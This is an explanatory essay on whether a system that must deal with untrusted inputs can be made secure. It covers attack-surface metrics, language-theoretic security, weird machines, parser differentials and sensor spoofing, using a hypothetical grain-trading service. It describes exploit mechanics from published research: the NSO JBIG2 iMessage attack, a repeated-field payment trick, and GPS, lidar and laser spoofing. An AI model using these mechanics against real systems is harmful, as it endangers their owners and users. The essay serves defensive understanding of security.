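# Irreducible attack surface: can a system that must deal with an untrusted world be made secure?

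## The argument and the terms it uses

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points at which an outsider can send data to the system, receive data from it or otherwise influence it. Engineers routinely shrink attack surfaces by closing network ports, removing rarely used features and taking away privileges that programs don't need. Pessimists in computer security argue that any system that does useful work has to deal with an untrusted world, so some exposure always remains, and an able enough attacker can exploit it. Geer, in *A Rubicon*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, quotes a blunt version from John McAfee, namesake of the well-known security software: "Any logical structure that humans can conceive will be susceptible to hacking." Optimists reply that a skilled defender can remove every flaw from the points that remain, or can arrange the system so that a break-in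 at any one of them does little harm.

Take an automated service that buys grain, hires trucks and ships to move it, and sells it on. It can do none of this without taking in data from outside:

- orders, offers, contracts and scanned invoices from buyers and sellers
- prices from exchanges, weather forecasts and notices from ports
- readings from sensors on trucks, silos and weighbridges, many of which stand on other people's property
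- replies from the computers of banks, carriers and customs offices
- updates to its own software, much of which other firms wrote

Other kinds of software have a similar list. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) studied 1,444 published reports of vulnerabilities and weaknesses and recorded where attackers get in. Besides the obvious input boxes and file uploads, they found configuration files, environment variables, attached devices, plug-ins, and install and update operations.

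### Measuring exposure

The attack surface began as an informal measure. Michael Howard of Microsoft listed the features of Windows that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, gave each a weight and added up the weights. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing describe the aim as counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. The totals for seven versions of Windows matched what people already believed about their relative security, but the weights came from experts' judgment. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) report that they found no systematic way to assign weights when they tried the method on Linux, and they replaced the method with a formal definition.

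They model a system as an I/O automaton, a mathematical machine with a set of states and three kinds of action. Input actions bring data in from the environment, output actions send data out to it, and internal actions are invisible from outside. The environment of a system *s* has three parts: a user *U*, who stands for the attacker; a data store *D*, which holds files and other shared items; and the set *T* of all other systems. A direct entry point of *s* is an input action for which *U*, *D* or some system in *T* has an output action of the same name. When one of them performs that output action, data passes into *s*. In the grain service, the routine that receives an order is a direct entry point, and so is the routine that asks a bank for a balance, because the bank supplies the answer even though the service starts the exchange.

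Data rarely stops at the first routine. If the order routine hands the customer's name to a routine that checks credit, the credit routine is an indirect entry point, and so is anything to which it passes the name in turn. Exit points mirror all this for data on its way out. The attack surface of *s* is then a triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩, where

- *M* is the set of entry and exit points, which Manadhata and Wing call methods;
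- *C* is the set of channels, such as sockets, through which outsiders reach those methods;
- *I* is the set of untrusted data items, meaning persistent items such as files and database records that both the system and the attacker can use.

These resources do not all matter equally, so each gets a weight equal to its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes control of the method gains that privilege. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, because a raw socket carries any bytes, while a stricter protocol limits what an attacker can send. For a data item, it depends on type, because a file can hold executable code and a Windows registry entry cannot. Effort means the access rights the attacker must first acquire. Adding the weights separately for methods,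 channels and data gives the measurement, which is again a triple.

Manadhata and Wing concede that the choice of numbers is subjective and can give awkward results. In their example, a system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 scores worse than a system with one entry point of weight 999, although most people would judge the first to be safer. They therefore compare only similar systems, such as two mail servers or two versions of one product. Among similar systems, the measure seems to track real differences in security. They cite anecdotal evidence from industry that the Sasser, Zotob and Nachi worms failed to affect some versions of Windows whose attack surface Microsoft had reduced.

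For machinery, the weights need a physical scale. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tamimi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) adapts the measure to power grids and scores damage by its effect on the physical process, such as the megawatts of load a false command would cut off. The grain service would need a similar scale for a falsified silo reading, perhaps tonnes of grain spoiled.

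### Attack surface, vulnerability, trust boundary, trusted computing base

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* much as the formal account does, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An attempt can succeed only if there is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make the system break its security policy. The security policy specifies what outsiders must not be able to read, change or disrupt. For the grain service, it might include the rules that no trader can see a rival's bids and that no payment leaves without a signed contract.

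The flaw can lie outside the code. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* also covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces an internet security glossary's definition, which includes flaws in design and operation. A clerk who approves any invoice under a certain sum may be a vulnerability in this sense.

Exposure and vulnerability can vary independently. A large attack surface does not imply many flaws, as Manadhata and Wing stress, and a small one may contain a disastrous flaw. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) adds that reducing the surface does not always make a system safer, because uninstalling a security program removes its protection along with some entry points.

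A trust boundary is the line where data passes from parties the system does not control into parts it relies on. Entry points lie along such lines. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives examples between the public internet and a private network, and also within a single machine, such as between separate processes or between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. A large system therefore has many trust boundaries, and a message may cross several. Because the word "trust" misleads some learners, the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* favors plain "boundary". In this literature, trusting a component means depending on it, whether or not it deserves that.

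The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) uses the term more narrowly, for all the access control mechanisms of an operating system. Some components in the base are hard for outsiders to reach, such as the chip that stores the grain service's signing keys. A program that draws delivery maps for customers and has no access to contracts or money is outside the base, even though it is wide open to outsiders. The map program is a compartment, a part with such limited rights that capturing it does not by itself give control of the rest.

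### The four premises

With these terms the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. A useful system must interact with parties that it does not control.
2. Interaction lets those parties choose some of the system's inputs.
3. No check guarantees that every input it accepts is harmless.
4. A proof of security covers only a model of the system, and an adversary may break the assumptions on which the model rests.

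The first premise is close to a definition of the systems at issue. A grain trader, for example, cannot trade in total isolation.

The second premise depends on the word "choose". A broken sensor sends wrong readings, but nobody has selected them to do the most harm, and two spare sensors can outvote it. Geer observes that against a deliberate opponent, redundancy adds risk because it replicates the same weakness. Someone who has learned how to fool one silo sensor can fool three of the same make. How much an outsider can choose varies from input to input. A customer chooses the text in the address field of an order but has no direct say over the market price of wheat. The premise requires only that an outsider has some choice over each input.

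The third premise concerns the code at the boundary. Much of it consists of parsers, programs that turn incoming bytes into structured data and reject whatever does not fit the format. A parser can establish that an order has a date, a quantity and a price in the right places, but not that the buyer intends to pay. Whether the order is harmless also depends on everything the service later does with it. The premise is too strong if it covers all inputs, since an engineer can exhaustively test an input with only two possible values. The version worth considering concerns inputs as rich as trade and cooperation require.

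The fourth premise addresses formal verification, the most ambitious defense available. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program, as modelled, meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the program must do. Every such proof also relies on environmental assumptions, which are conditions it takes as given, such as that the processor executes instructions correctly and that operators keep their keys secret. An attacker who cannot refute the proof can look for an assumption that fails or an effect that the specification does not mention. One such effect is a side channel, which leaks information through timing, power use or something similar. For example, the grain service might provably never disclose its highest acceptable price, yet take slightly longer to refuse a bid close to it.

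Manadhata and Wing accept that proofs could in principle remove every error relative to a given specification, and therefore every vulnerability. They give four reasons why this rarely happens. Explicit assumptions can change, so something that was not an error becomes one; people seldom write formal specifications; practical tools sacrifice either soundness or completeness; and nobody knows which errors future attackers will learn to exploit.

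Even if all four premises are true, they support a weaker conclusion than pessimists usually draw. They imply that a defender can't be sure the inputs are harmless, but not that the system accepts a harmful one. The grain service might contain no exploitable flaw even though its owners can't prove it. Concluding that a flaw exists requires further evidence, either a mathematical result about checking or a record of attacks on systems whose builders did everything right.

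### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Writers who call an attack surface irreducible may have any of three conclusions in mind: that entry points cannot reach zero, that exploitable vulnerabilities cannot reach zero, or that serious damage cannot be prevented. The risk formula from which Manadhata and Wing derive their measure is useful for telling them apart. For the methods of a system it is the sum

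Σ *p*(*m*) · *r*(*m*), taken over every method *m* in *M*,

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the method has an exploitable vulnerability and *r*(*m*) is its ratio of damage potential to effort. If entry points cannot reach zero, this sum always has at least one term. Nothing follows about the size of the term, which is zero whenever *p*(*m*) is zero. If vulnerabilities cannot reach zero, at least one *p*(*m*) stays above zero whatever the defender does, but the matching *r*(*m*) may be tiny. For serious damage to be unpreventable, a flaw has to persist somewhere that matters.

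The conclusion about entry points is nearly trivial, because a service that receives a single order has an entry point by definition. The first two premises are enough to establish it, and the other two are not needed. Manadhata and Wing define a potential attack as any run of the system and its environment that includes one of the system's input or output actions, so an honest purchase of ten tonnes of wheat is a potential attack. They prove that if two systems are alike except that one has extra resources on its attack surface, the set of potential attacks on that system is strictly larger. The theorem is relevant to developers who are about to add a feature, but it does not show that any of the attacks would work.

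A small counterexample shows that an entry point does not imply a vulnerability. Suppose the grain depot has a lamp at its gate, and passing drivers can switch it on or off by sending one bit. The security policy is that outsiders must not read or alter the depot's records. The lamp has two states and the input has two values, so an engineer can check all four cases. The entry point is permanent, but there is no vulnerability under this policy as long as the wiring matches the diagram. A pessimist will ask what happens if a driver applies the wrong voltage. That is a reasonable question, but it relies on the premise about assumptions rather than on the mere existence of an entry point.

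A permanent vulnerability also doesn't imply serious damage. If the program that draws delivery maps will always have some flaw but is well isolated from the rest of the system, an attacker who captures it can spoil only the maps. The four premises don't address the size of losses, so the conclusion about damage needs a fifth premise, that either some unavoidable flaw is in a component that controls something valuable or an attacker can combine minor flaws to reach such a component. Damage can also occur without any fault in the code, as when a supplier sends a correctly formatted certificate for grain it never delivered. Whether that counts as a vulnerability depends on how the owners wrote the policy.

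Manadhata and Wing ignore these distinctions for a practical reason. No one can estimate *p*(*m*) well, so they set it to 1 for every method, because a method with no known flaw may have an undiscovered one. That is sensible caution when choosing between two file servers, but in an argument about whether a flawless interface is possible, it would assume the point in dispute. Geer is similarly careful when he writes that offense has a permanent structural advantage over defense. Others contest this claim, and he calls it a conservative assumption, the kind a prudent planner makes.

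### When neither side is careless

Much of the ordinary evidence for pessimism comes from defenders who made avoidable mistakes. Pendleton and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a schematic picture of one computer under twelve attacks, six of which succeed. One succeeds because the user clicks on a malicious link, one because the password is easy to guess, and one because nobody has installed an available patch. Two others use flaws that the defender does not yet know about, and the last uses a leaked cryptographic key. The proportions in the picture are illustrative, not data, but a tireless and competent defender would stop the first three attacks and might well stop more.

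Highly capable AI systems could be such defenders. Geer saw an early sign in August 2016, when the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, showed that fully automatic programs would soon manage a level of defense that had until then required human experts. He also noted that all security tools are dual-use, so attackers could use the same skill. In a conflict between two such AI systems, neither could count on the other to forget a patch or reuse a password. The past frequency of break-ins would then be a poor guide to the outcome, which would depend on the exposure that remains without such carelessness.

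In that setting, a sufficiently capable defender could reduce three of Manadhata and Wing's four obstacles to error-free software. It could write the missing specifications and build better proof tools, and it might find errors before future attackers exploit them. The fourth obstacle, changes in the environment, is harder to deal with because other parties make many of the changes, and one of those parties may be the adversary. The attack surface itself would not change, since Manadhata and Wing define it without reference to the attacker's skill or resources.

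The three conclusions have very different consequences for such a conflict. Permanent entry points are compatible with defense dominance, a state in which protecting a system costs so much less than breaking it that comparably equipped attackers usually fail. Permanent vulnerabilities are also compatible with it if the remaining flaws cost more to find than they are worth. But if no amount of spending could prevent serious damage, a system that traded with a capable rival would give that rival the means to do such damage, and could avoid this only by not trading.

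## Parsing messages and interoperating with other systems

The most technical defense of the premise that no check guarantees harmless input comes from language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a research program that applies the mathematics of formal languages to code that handles input. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the central idea. A formal language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that generates the set. The valid messages of a protocol or file format form such a language, and the code that accepts them and rejects everything else is a recognizer for it. Every parser contains a recognizer, even if its programmer didn't think of it that way. For the grain service, checking an order means deciding whether a string of bytes belongs to the language of orders.

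In Farrow (2020), *Interview with Sergey Bratus*, the LangSec researcher explains that a parser has to behave predictably on any input, whereas engineers design a bridge for a stated wind speed and a chip for a stated range of temperatures. Whether a programmer can predict the parser's behavior depends largely on the input language.

### From order forms to programs

The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by expressive power. Each rank corresponds to a kind of machine just strong enough to recognize its languages. The grain service could meet all of them:

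- **Regular.** A quantity such as "250t" is a run of digits followed by a letter. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, can check it.
- **Deterministic context-free.** A shipment contains lots, which contain smaller lots, to any depth, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. The recognizer needs a stack, a pile of notes of which it can see only the top one. It never has to guess its next move.
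- **General context-free.** A lot code reads the same backward as forward, such as "abba", with no mark in the middle. A machine with a stack can store the first half and compare it with the second, but it has to guess where the middle is.
- **Context-sensitive.** A message lists some number of lots, then equally many prices, then equally many delivery dates. A single stack can match the prices against the lots, but it has used up its notes by the time the dates arrive. The recognizer needs working memory in proportion to the length of the message.
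- **Recursively enumerable.** A buyer sends a small program that calculates a bid, and the program counts as valid if it eventually finishes. The recognizer is a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory. It runs the program and accepts if the program stops.

Mathematicians call a question decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. Two such questions matter most here.

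| Class of language | Is this message valid? | Do these two grammars define the same language? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | decidable | decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | decidable | decidable |
| General context-free | decidable | undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | decidable | undecidable |
| Recursively enumerable | undecidable | undecidable |

Whether a message is valid, which theorists call membership, becomes undecidable only in the last row. If the buyer's program has been running for an hour, the recognizer can't determine whether it will finish in another minute or never, and no better recognizer can do so for all programs. This limit applies to the class as a whole, but some languages in it are easy to recognize, since it includes all the simpler ones. Sassaman and colleagues point out that a sender could use malicious input to keep a parser this powerful running forever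 or make it perform arbitrary computation.

Equivalence fails much earlier. Suppose the grain service and a carrier have each written a context-free grammar for delivery notes and want to know whether the two grammars accept exactly the same notes. No algorithm can answer this for every pair of context-free grammars. For deterministic ones an algorithm exists, though Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, call it hardly practical for software developers. Containment, the question whether every note that one grammar accepts is also acceptable to the other, is undecidable even for deterministic grammars. (Sassaman and colleagues treat "deterministic" and "unambiguous" as the same thing, which is a slip. The codes that read the same in both directions have an unambiguous grammar, but no deterministic stack machine recognizes them.)

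Most network protocols contain a field that gives the length of another field, so Sassaman and colleagues class them as at least context-sensitive. If they are right, a program can still decide whether any single message is valid. In ordinary communication between systems, then, checking messages is less of a problem than comparing the programs that check them.

In these theorems, "undecidable" means that no method works for every case, but a particular pair of grammars may still be easy to compare. The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Momot and colleagues concede that halting is decidable for a machine with bounded memory, although deciding it is often impractical. The hierarchy is therefore a guide to difficulty, but it does not prove that any particular parser must fail.

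### Weird machines

When an invalid message gets past the recognizer, the program keeps running on data its code was not written to handle. Each piece of code still has a definite effect, which an attacker can learn and use as an instruction. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, describe how attackers came to string such pieces together, so that a carefully built input acts as a program and part of the target acts as the computer that runs it. They call this unintended computer a "weird machine", a term that *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. On their account, a working exploit is a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation its designers believed impossible.

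Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, makes the idea exact. He starts from the intended finite-state machine, which is the system the developer meant to build, with its states, inputs and outputs. The actual program imitates that machine on a general-purpose processor that has vastly more states. Dullien divides the processor's states into three sets that do not overlap:

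*Q*(cpu) = *Q*(sane) ∪ *Q*(transitory) ∪ *Q*(weird).

A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs only on the way from one sane state to another, whatever the attacker sends. All remaining states are weird. A programming error, a hardware fault or a corrupted copy of the program can put the processor into a weird state. From then on, code meant to turn sane states into other sane states operates on weird ones, and the attacker's inputs determine which code runs next. The resulting computing device is the weird machine.

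Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, entering a weird state from it, and sending inputs until the system violates one of its security properties. Strange behavior alone therefore doesn't count as exploitation. Whether a weird machine is dangerous depends on whether it can break the security policy, not on how much it can compute.

Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, analyzed an attack on Apple's iMessage that used spyware from the company NSO. The research group Citizen Lab had captured a sample when someone used the spyware against a Saudi activist. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number or Apple username, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Apple wanted the short animations known as GIFs to loop endlessly, so iMessage processed any attachment whose name ended in ".gif" before it displayed the message. The library it used ignored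 the name and guessed the format from the contents. A sender could therefore reach more than 20 image decoders, some of them for obscure and complicated formats.

The attackers sent a PDF file that contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing scanned pages. When the decoder added up some sizes, the total overflowed, so it reserved too little memory and wrote past the end. The drawing commands in the rest of the image could then act on memory outside the page's bitmap. JBIG2 has no scripting language, but its commands can combine patches of black and white pixels with logical operations, which are enough to build any digital circuit. The attackers used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer with registers and a 64-bit adder, and ran the next stage of the attack on it.

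In Dullien's terms, the overflow led to the weird state and the drawing commands were the instructions. The attackers got in through an arithmetic error that a careful programmer can avoid, not through undecidability, and the richness of the format determined what they could do afterward. An attack also doesn't need such an elaborate construction. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later attack through WebP, another image format. The analyst at first expected to find a second computer made of image features, but was completely wrong.

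Beer and Groß call an exploit that needs no click "a weapon against which there is no defense". That is true for the phone's owner, but its designer does have defenses. Within about six weeks of fixing the flaw, Apple had cut the formats that a sender could reach without a click and moved GIF decoding into an isolated process.

Dullien also shows that an error may not give the attacker anything useful. His example is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who sends the right password receives the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The security property is that nobody can do better than guess, so an attacker who sends *n* messages has at most an *n*/2³² chance of obtaining a given secret. Dullien writes two versions of the server and lets the attacker stop either one at any moment and flip one bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

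One version keeps its pairs in linked lists, where each record holds the address of the next. The attacker changes one address, which makes the server read a record out of alignment. When the server deletes that record, it overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker knows, and the attacker uses that number to ask for the secret. The other version keeps its pairs in a plain array. Dullien proves that an attacker who cannot flip bits could match any gain from a bit flip there in at most 10,000 extra steps, which is negligible next to 2³².

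The proof covers a toy computer and a single flipped bit, and it assumes the array version is secure when nobody tampers with memory. Dullien says similar statements about complex systems are extremely difficult to make, and he expects most such systems to be exploitable if attackers have enough time to prepare. Still, the example refutes the claim that every memory corruption leads to a breach.

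### When two parsers disagree

A message can also do harm without putting either program that reads it into a weird state. Suppose the grain service handles payment requests with two programs. A checker approves any request for up to $10,000 and refers larger ones to a person. An executor takes approved requests and instructs the bank. A supplier sends this:

`payee=Hill Farm; amount=900; amount=90000`

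1. The checker searches for the field "amount", finds 900, stops searching and approves the request.
2. It passes the original message to the executor.
3. The executor reads every field in turn and stores its value under its name. It stores 900 as the amount, then replaces it with 90,000.
4. The bank pays $90,000.

Neither program has crashed or corrupted memory, and either rule for repeated fields would be reasonable if both programs followed it. LangSec researchers call this kind of disagreement a parser differential. If *C*(*m*) is the meaning the checker extracts from a message *m*, and *E*(*m*) is the meaning the executor extracts, the service is safe only if *C*(*m*) = *E*(*m*) for every message the checker approves.

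This requirement goes beyond the equivalence problem in the table, which concerns only whether two grammars accept the same strings. The checker and the executor may accept the same strings but read different amounts from the same message. An algorithm that compared their languages would find no difference, so the designer must specify what each valid message means as well as keep the format simple enough for such an algorithm.

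Sassaman and colleagues note that the standard for web addresses does not specify how a server should treat a repeated field name. Implementers made different choices, which attackers have used to override values and get past filters. Sassaman and colleagues also describe an attack on the certificates that browsers use to verify a website's identity. An attacker requests a certificate for a name that begins with a well-known company's address, continues with a null character and ends with the attacker's own domain. The certificate authority reads the whole name, confirms that the attacker owns the domain at the end, and signs the certificate. Some browsers treat the null character as the end of the name, so they accept the certificate as the company's.

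Such disagreements also arise within a single firm's products. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Psychic Paper" flaw in Apple's iOS. iOS used at least four parsers for XML, a common format for structured text, and three of them treated slightly malformed comment markers differently. An app could therefore forge its own entitlements, or permissions, by listing them so that one parser skipped them as a comment and another took them as genuine.

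Adding a filter in front of a weak program doesn't necessarily help, because the filter has its own parser. An intrusion detection system, which watches incoming traffic for attacks, has to interpret that traffic exactly as its target does, or an attacker can send something that looks harmless to the monitor but harms the target. Sassaman and colleagues argue that such a monitor replaces the undecidable problem of whether an input is valid with the undecidable problem of whether two parsers are equivalent. Programming languages that prevent memory corruption don't solve the problem either. If the checker and the executor were both written in such a language, the bank would still pay $90,000. Bratus told Farrow in 2020 that fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs, had become very good at finding memory corruption, but that nobody had an effective way of using it to find parser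 differentials.

When one owner controls both programs, the problem is easy to fix. The owner can use the same parser in both, make the service reject any request with a repeated field, or make the checker pass on the amount it approved instead of the original text. Android had a group of flaws known as Master Key, in which, according to Momot and colleagues, the component that verified an app package's signature and the component that installed the package parsed its contents differently. Android's developers eventually fixed this in part by giving both components the same parser.

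### Formats and habits that come from others

A trader can't install its own parser at the bank. It usually can't inspect the bank's parser either, and the bank may replace it without notice. Careful tests of today's messages reveal some disagreements between the two parsers, but they cover only the versions in use at the time.

Systems also inherit formats and code from elsewhere. Apple's messaging app had no need for JBIG2, a compression scheme for office scanners, but could decode it because JBIG2 is part of PDF and the app's image library could read PDFs. Apple's decoder came from Xpdf, an open-source program. Old code is common in small devices too. Ali and colleagues discuss Ripple20, a set of flaws in networking software that is more than 20 years old and runs in hundreds of millions of embedded systems, many of them hard to find and repair. The sensors in a grain silo could easily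 contain something similar.

Formats tend to gain computational power as people want them to do more. Sassaman and colleagues observe that HTML4, an earlier language for web pages, could not express arbitrary computation (it was not Turing-complete), but that its successor HTML5 can when combined with style sheets.

A further pressure comes from Jon Postel's famous advice, in the 1981 specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, that programs should "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Allman's *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011) explains that Postel wanted separately written programs to work together as widely as possible. The advice helped with that, but tolerance tends to spread. If a carrier's software leaves out a closing bracket and the grain service quietly repairs the message, the carrier never learns of its mistake.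 Other buyers then have to repair it too or lose the carrier's business, and they may put the missing bracket in a different place. After a few years, the format in practice is whatever the largest participants tolerate. Nobody has written it down, so every parser relies on its own programmers' guesses.

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel’s Robustness Principle*, partly blame misreadings of the principle for the spread of insecurity on the internet. Thomson (2018), in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, grants that tolerance helps systems interoperate but warns of long-term damage to protocols. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards, later published a version of his document. Momot and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The library should have discarded requests whose contents were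 shorter than their stated length. Instead it accepted them, and its replies could include private data from memory.

In Postel's defense, John, a contributor to a mailing list on Unix history, reports hearing from people who knew Postel that he meant programs should be lenient where a specification is ambiguous, not that they should accept messages that are plainly wrong. This account is secondhand, but it fits another of Postel's instructions, which John also mentions, that programs should be ready for arbitrary garbage so that they can reject it. *The Postel Principle Patch* replaces Postel's rule with "Be definite about what you accept", but concedes that liberality worked best for simpler protocols. Momot and colleagues suggest that anyone who must support a partner's faulty software should add the faulty variant to the specification. Everyone then knows what the parser accepts, though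 it accepts more than before.

How strict a system can be about the messages it accepts depends partly on its owner's bargaining power. A very large buyer can reject a malformed delivery note and expect the carrier to fix its software, but if a small trader rejects a malformed notice from the customs office, its ship is held up in port.

### Choosing a simple language

The undecidability results concern arbitrary languages, but a designer needs only one language and can choose a simple one. The grain service could require that every order have the same six fields in the same sequence, with a limit on the number of digits. Each field would appear exactly once, so no valid order could contain two amounts. This language is regular, so a small finite-state machine can check every order, and two implementers can verify that their grammars agree.

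LangSec's founders proposed it as a remedy, which pessimists leave out when they cite it for the claim that inputs can't be checked. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to treat a parser's computing power as a privilege and grant as little of it as possible. Momot and colleagues recommend formats no more complex than deterministic context-free ones. They want a parser to check the whole input before any other code acts on it, and they prefer parsers generated from a grammar to those written by hand. Some parsers come with machine-checked proofs of correctness. LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security* calls this approach the only path to trustworthy software that takes untrusted input. That claim is too strong, because Dullien's array gets some of its safety from how it stores data after parsing.

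Momot and colleagues tested the diagnosis on the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that better input handling would have prevented 35. They attribute 13 of these mainly to checks scattered through the processing code, and 11 to attempts to process invalid input. The method would not have prevented the other 12, most of which concerned cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. Advocates of the method made these judgments in hindsight, about a single library, so the proportions are rough. But they attributed none of the 47 to an overly complex input language. A tireless programmer could have prevented most of the flaws in this sample, which is a problem for arguments that derive insecurity from undecidability.

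Even a perfect parser protects a system only if the rest of the program can safely handle every input the parser accepts. Ali and colleagues reviewed ten flaws from the summer of 2020 and found several that broke this condition. One was a correctly formatted photograph that made some Android phones restart endlessly when the owner set it as wallpaper. The phone converted the colors to another scheme, and one pixel then produced a brightness value beyond the permitted range. Another flaw had existed for 17 years in Windows software that looks up internet addresses. The software stored the length of a record as a 16-bit number, and an attacker could send a valid compressed record whose full length did not fit.

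The owner of such a program can shrink *L* by tightening the grammar or enlarge *H* by repairing the code. Finding *H* is the harder part. Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm that decides a nontrivial property of behavior for all programs, but proving that *L* lies inside *H* may be feasible for one program of moderate size. Formal verification aims to produce such a proof.

Ali and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, developers had not adopted LangSec much, and that nobody had studied whether its tools were easy to use. These obstacles would matter little to a highly capable AI system, which could rewrite its parsers without being deterred by the tedium.

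A lasting drawback of restricted message formats is that they can express less. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, lets people write contracts as programs in a deliberately Turing-complete language. In 2016 someone exploited an unforeseen consequence of one such program to take a large sum from an investment fund, The DAO. Ethereum charges a fee for each step a contract performs, but as Momot and colleagues observe, the fee did not limit how complex a contract's meaning could be. A trader who accepts only fixed forms avoids this danger but gives up contracts with unusual conditions. Letters and scanned contracts in ordinary language are more expressive still, and no grammar separates the safe ones from those that hide instructions to an automated reader. Two capable trading systems could agree on a very small format because a rich one would put each at risk. But either might insist on terms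 that a small format can't express, because the terms are profitable or because the other side will have trouble checking them.

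## Valid inputs that are false: sensors, prices and claims by trading partners

A message that passes a correct parser can still be false. Suppose a gauge in one of the grain service's silos sends "250t" after thieves have emptied the silo overnight. The gauge would send the same bytes if the silo held 250 tonnes, so a program that examines only the message can't tell whether it is true. The service needs evidence from outside the message, such as a reading from a second gauge or a report from someone who has looked inside the silo.

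This supports more directly than the undecidability results do the premise that no check guarantees harmless input, because choosing a simple format doesn't help. Any format can carry a false statement, even a single bit that stands for "full" or "empty". The argument doesn't rule out using outside evidence, which can establish whether many inputs are true, though the evidence costs money and may itself be false.

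### False readings from working sensors

A sensor converts a physical effect into numbers, so anyone who can reproduce the effect can influence the numbers. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that such an attack uses the sensor's own physical channel and doesn't interfere with the later digital processing. The software still receives a well-formed reading from the right device.

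Satellite navigation is a common target. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and those signals are very weak after traveling more than 20,000 kilometers. Civilian signals are unauthenticated and use public codes, as *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* (2018) explains, so an attacker can broadcast exact imitations at higher power. The receiver locks onto the stronger signals and computes a false position, speed and time. The equipment for this attack, called spoofing, can cost less than $100. Jamming, by contrast, overwhelms the signals with noise so that the receiver can't compute a position.

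*From Hormuz to the cockpit* (Kassas, 2026) mentions thieves who used GPS spoofing to steal two truckloads of tequila worth $1 million. It also explains that ships broadcast their GPS positions to avoid collisions, so a spoofed ship unknowingly misleads nearby vessels, port authorities and insurers. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that jamming and spoofing disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships around the Persian Gulf on February 28, 2026, at the start of the Iran war. Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant, although nobody was targeting commercial shipping. A captain who reported his position to the grain service that day could have made a false statement in good faith. The problem isn't confined to one war. Georgia Tech research covered in RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026)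 identified 22 places where spoofing is concentrated.

Motion sensors respond to sound. The gyroscope in a phone or drone contains a tiny vibrating structure, and rotation produces a measurable force on it. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes how sound at the structure's resonant frequency also shakes it, causing the sensor to report incorrect values. An attacker can make these values look like real motion because the chip measures the vibration only at intervals. Suppose it takes 1,000 readings a second and the sound shakes the structure exactly 1,000 times a second. Every reading is taken at the same point in the structure's swing, so the chip reports a steady motion that does not exist. In real devices the two frequencies rarely match exactly, so the false reading oscillates. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) presents two methods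 of adjusting the sound during each oscillation so that the errors add up in one direction. The experimenters used these methods to influence devices that acted on the readings.

Microphones respond to light. In *Light Commands* (2020), researchers aimed a laser at a voice assistant's microphone and varied the beam's brightness in the pattern of a spoken command. The microphone produced the same electrical signal that a voice would have. Assistants accepted commands from more than 100 meters away, and the beam also worked through glass.

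Lidar, which many self-driving vehicles use to detect obstacles, fires laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds indicates an object 15 meters away. An attacker who sends a pulse back at that moment adds a false point at 15 meters. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested whether adding a camera would reveal such false points. The researchers built a spoofer from a light detector, a laser and a lens, and placed it behind a car that a commercial lidar was observing. They could put stable false points at any distance along the line of sight behind that car. The camera images were consistent with the false points, because they showed a car in that direction and a camera is poor at judging distance. Depending on where the points were, the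 combined system could detect a car that wasn't there, miss a real one or put it in the wrong place. The lidar and the spoofer were stationary in these tests, and the researchers say nobody has fully demonstrated the attack with a moving spoofer.

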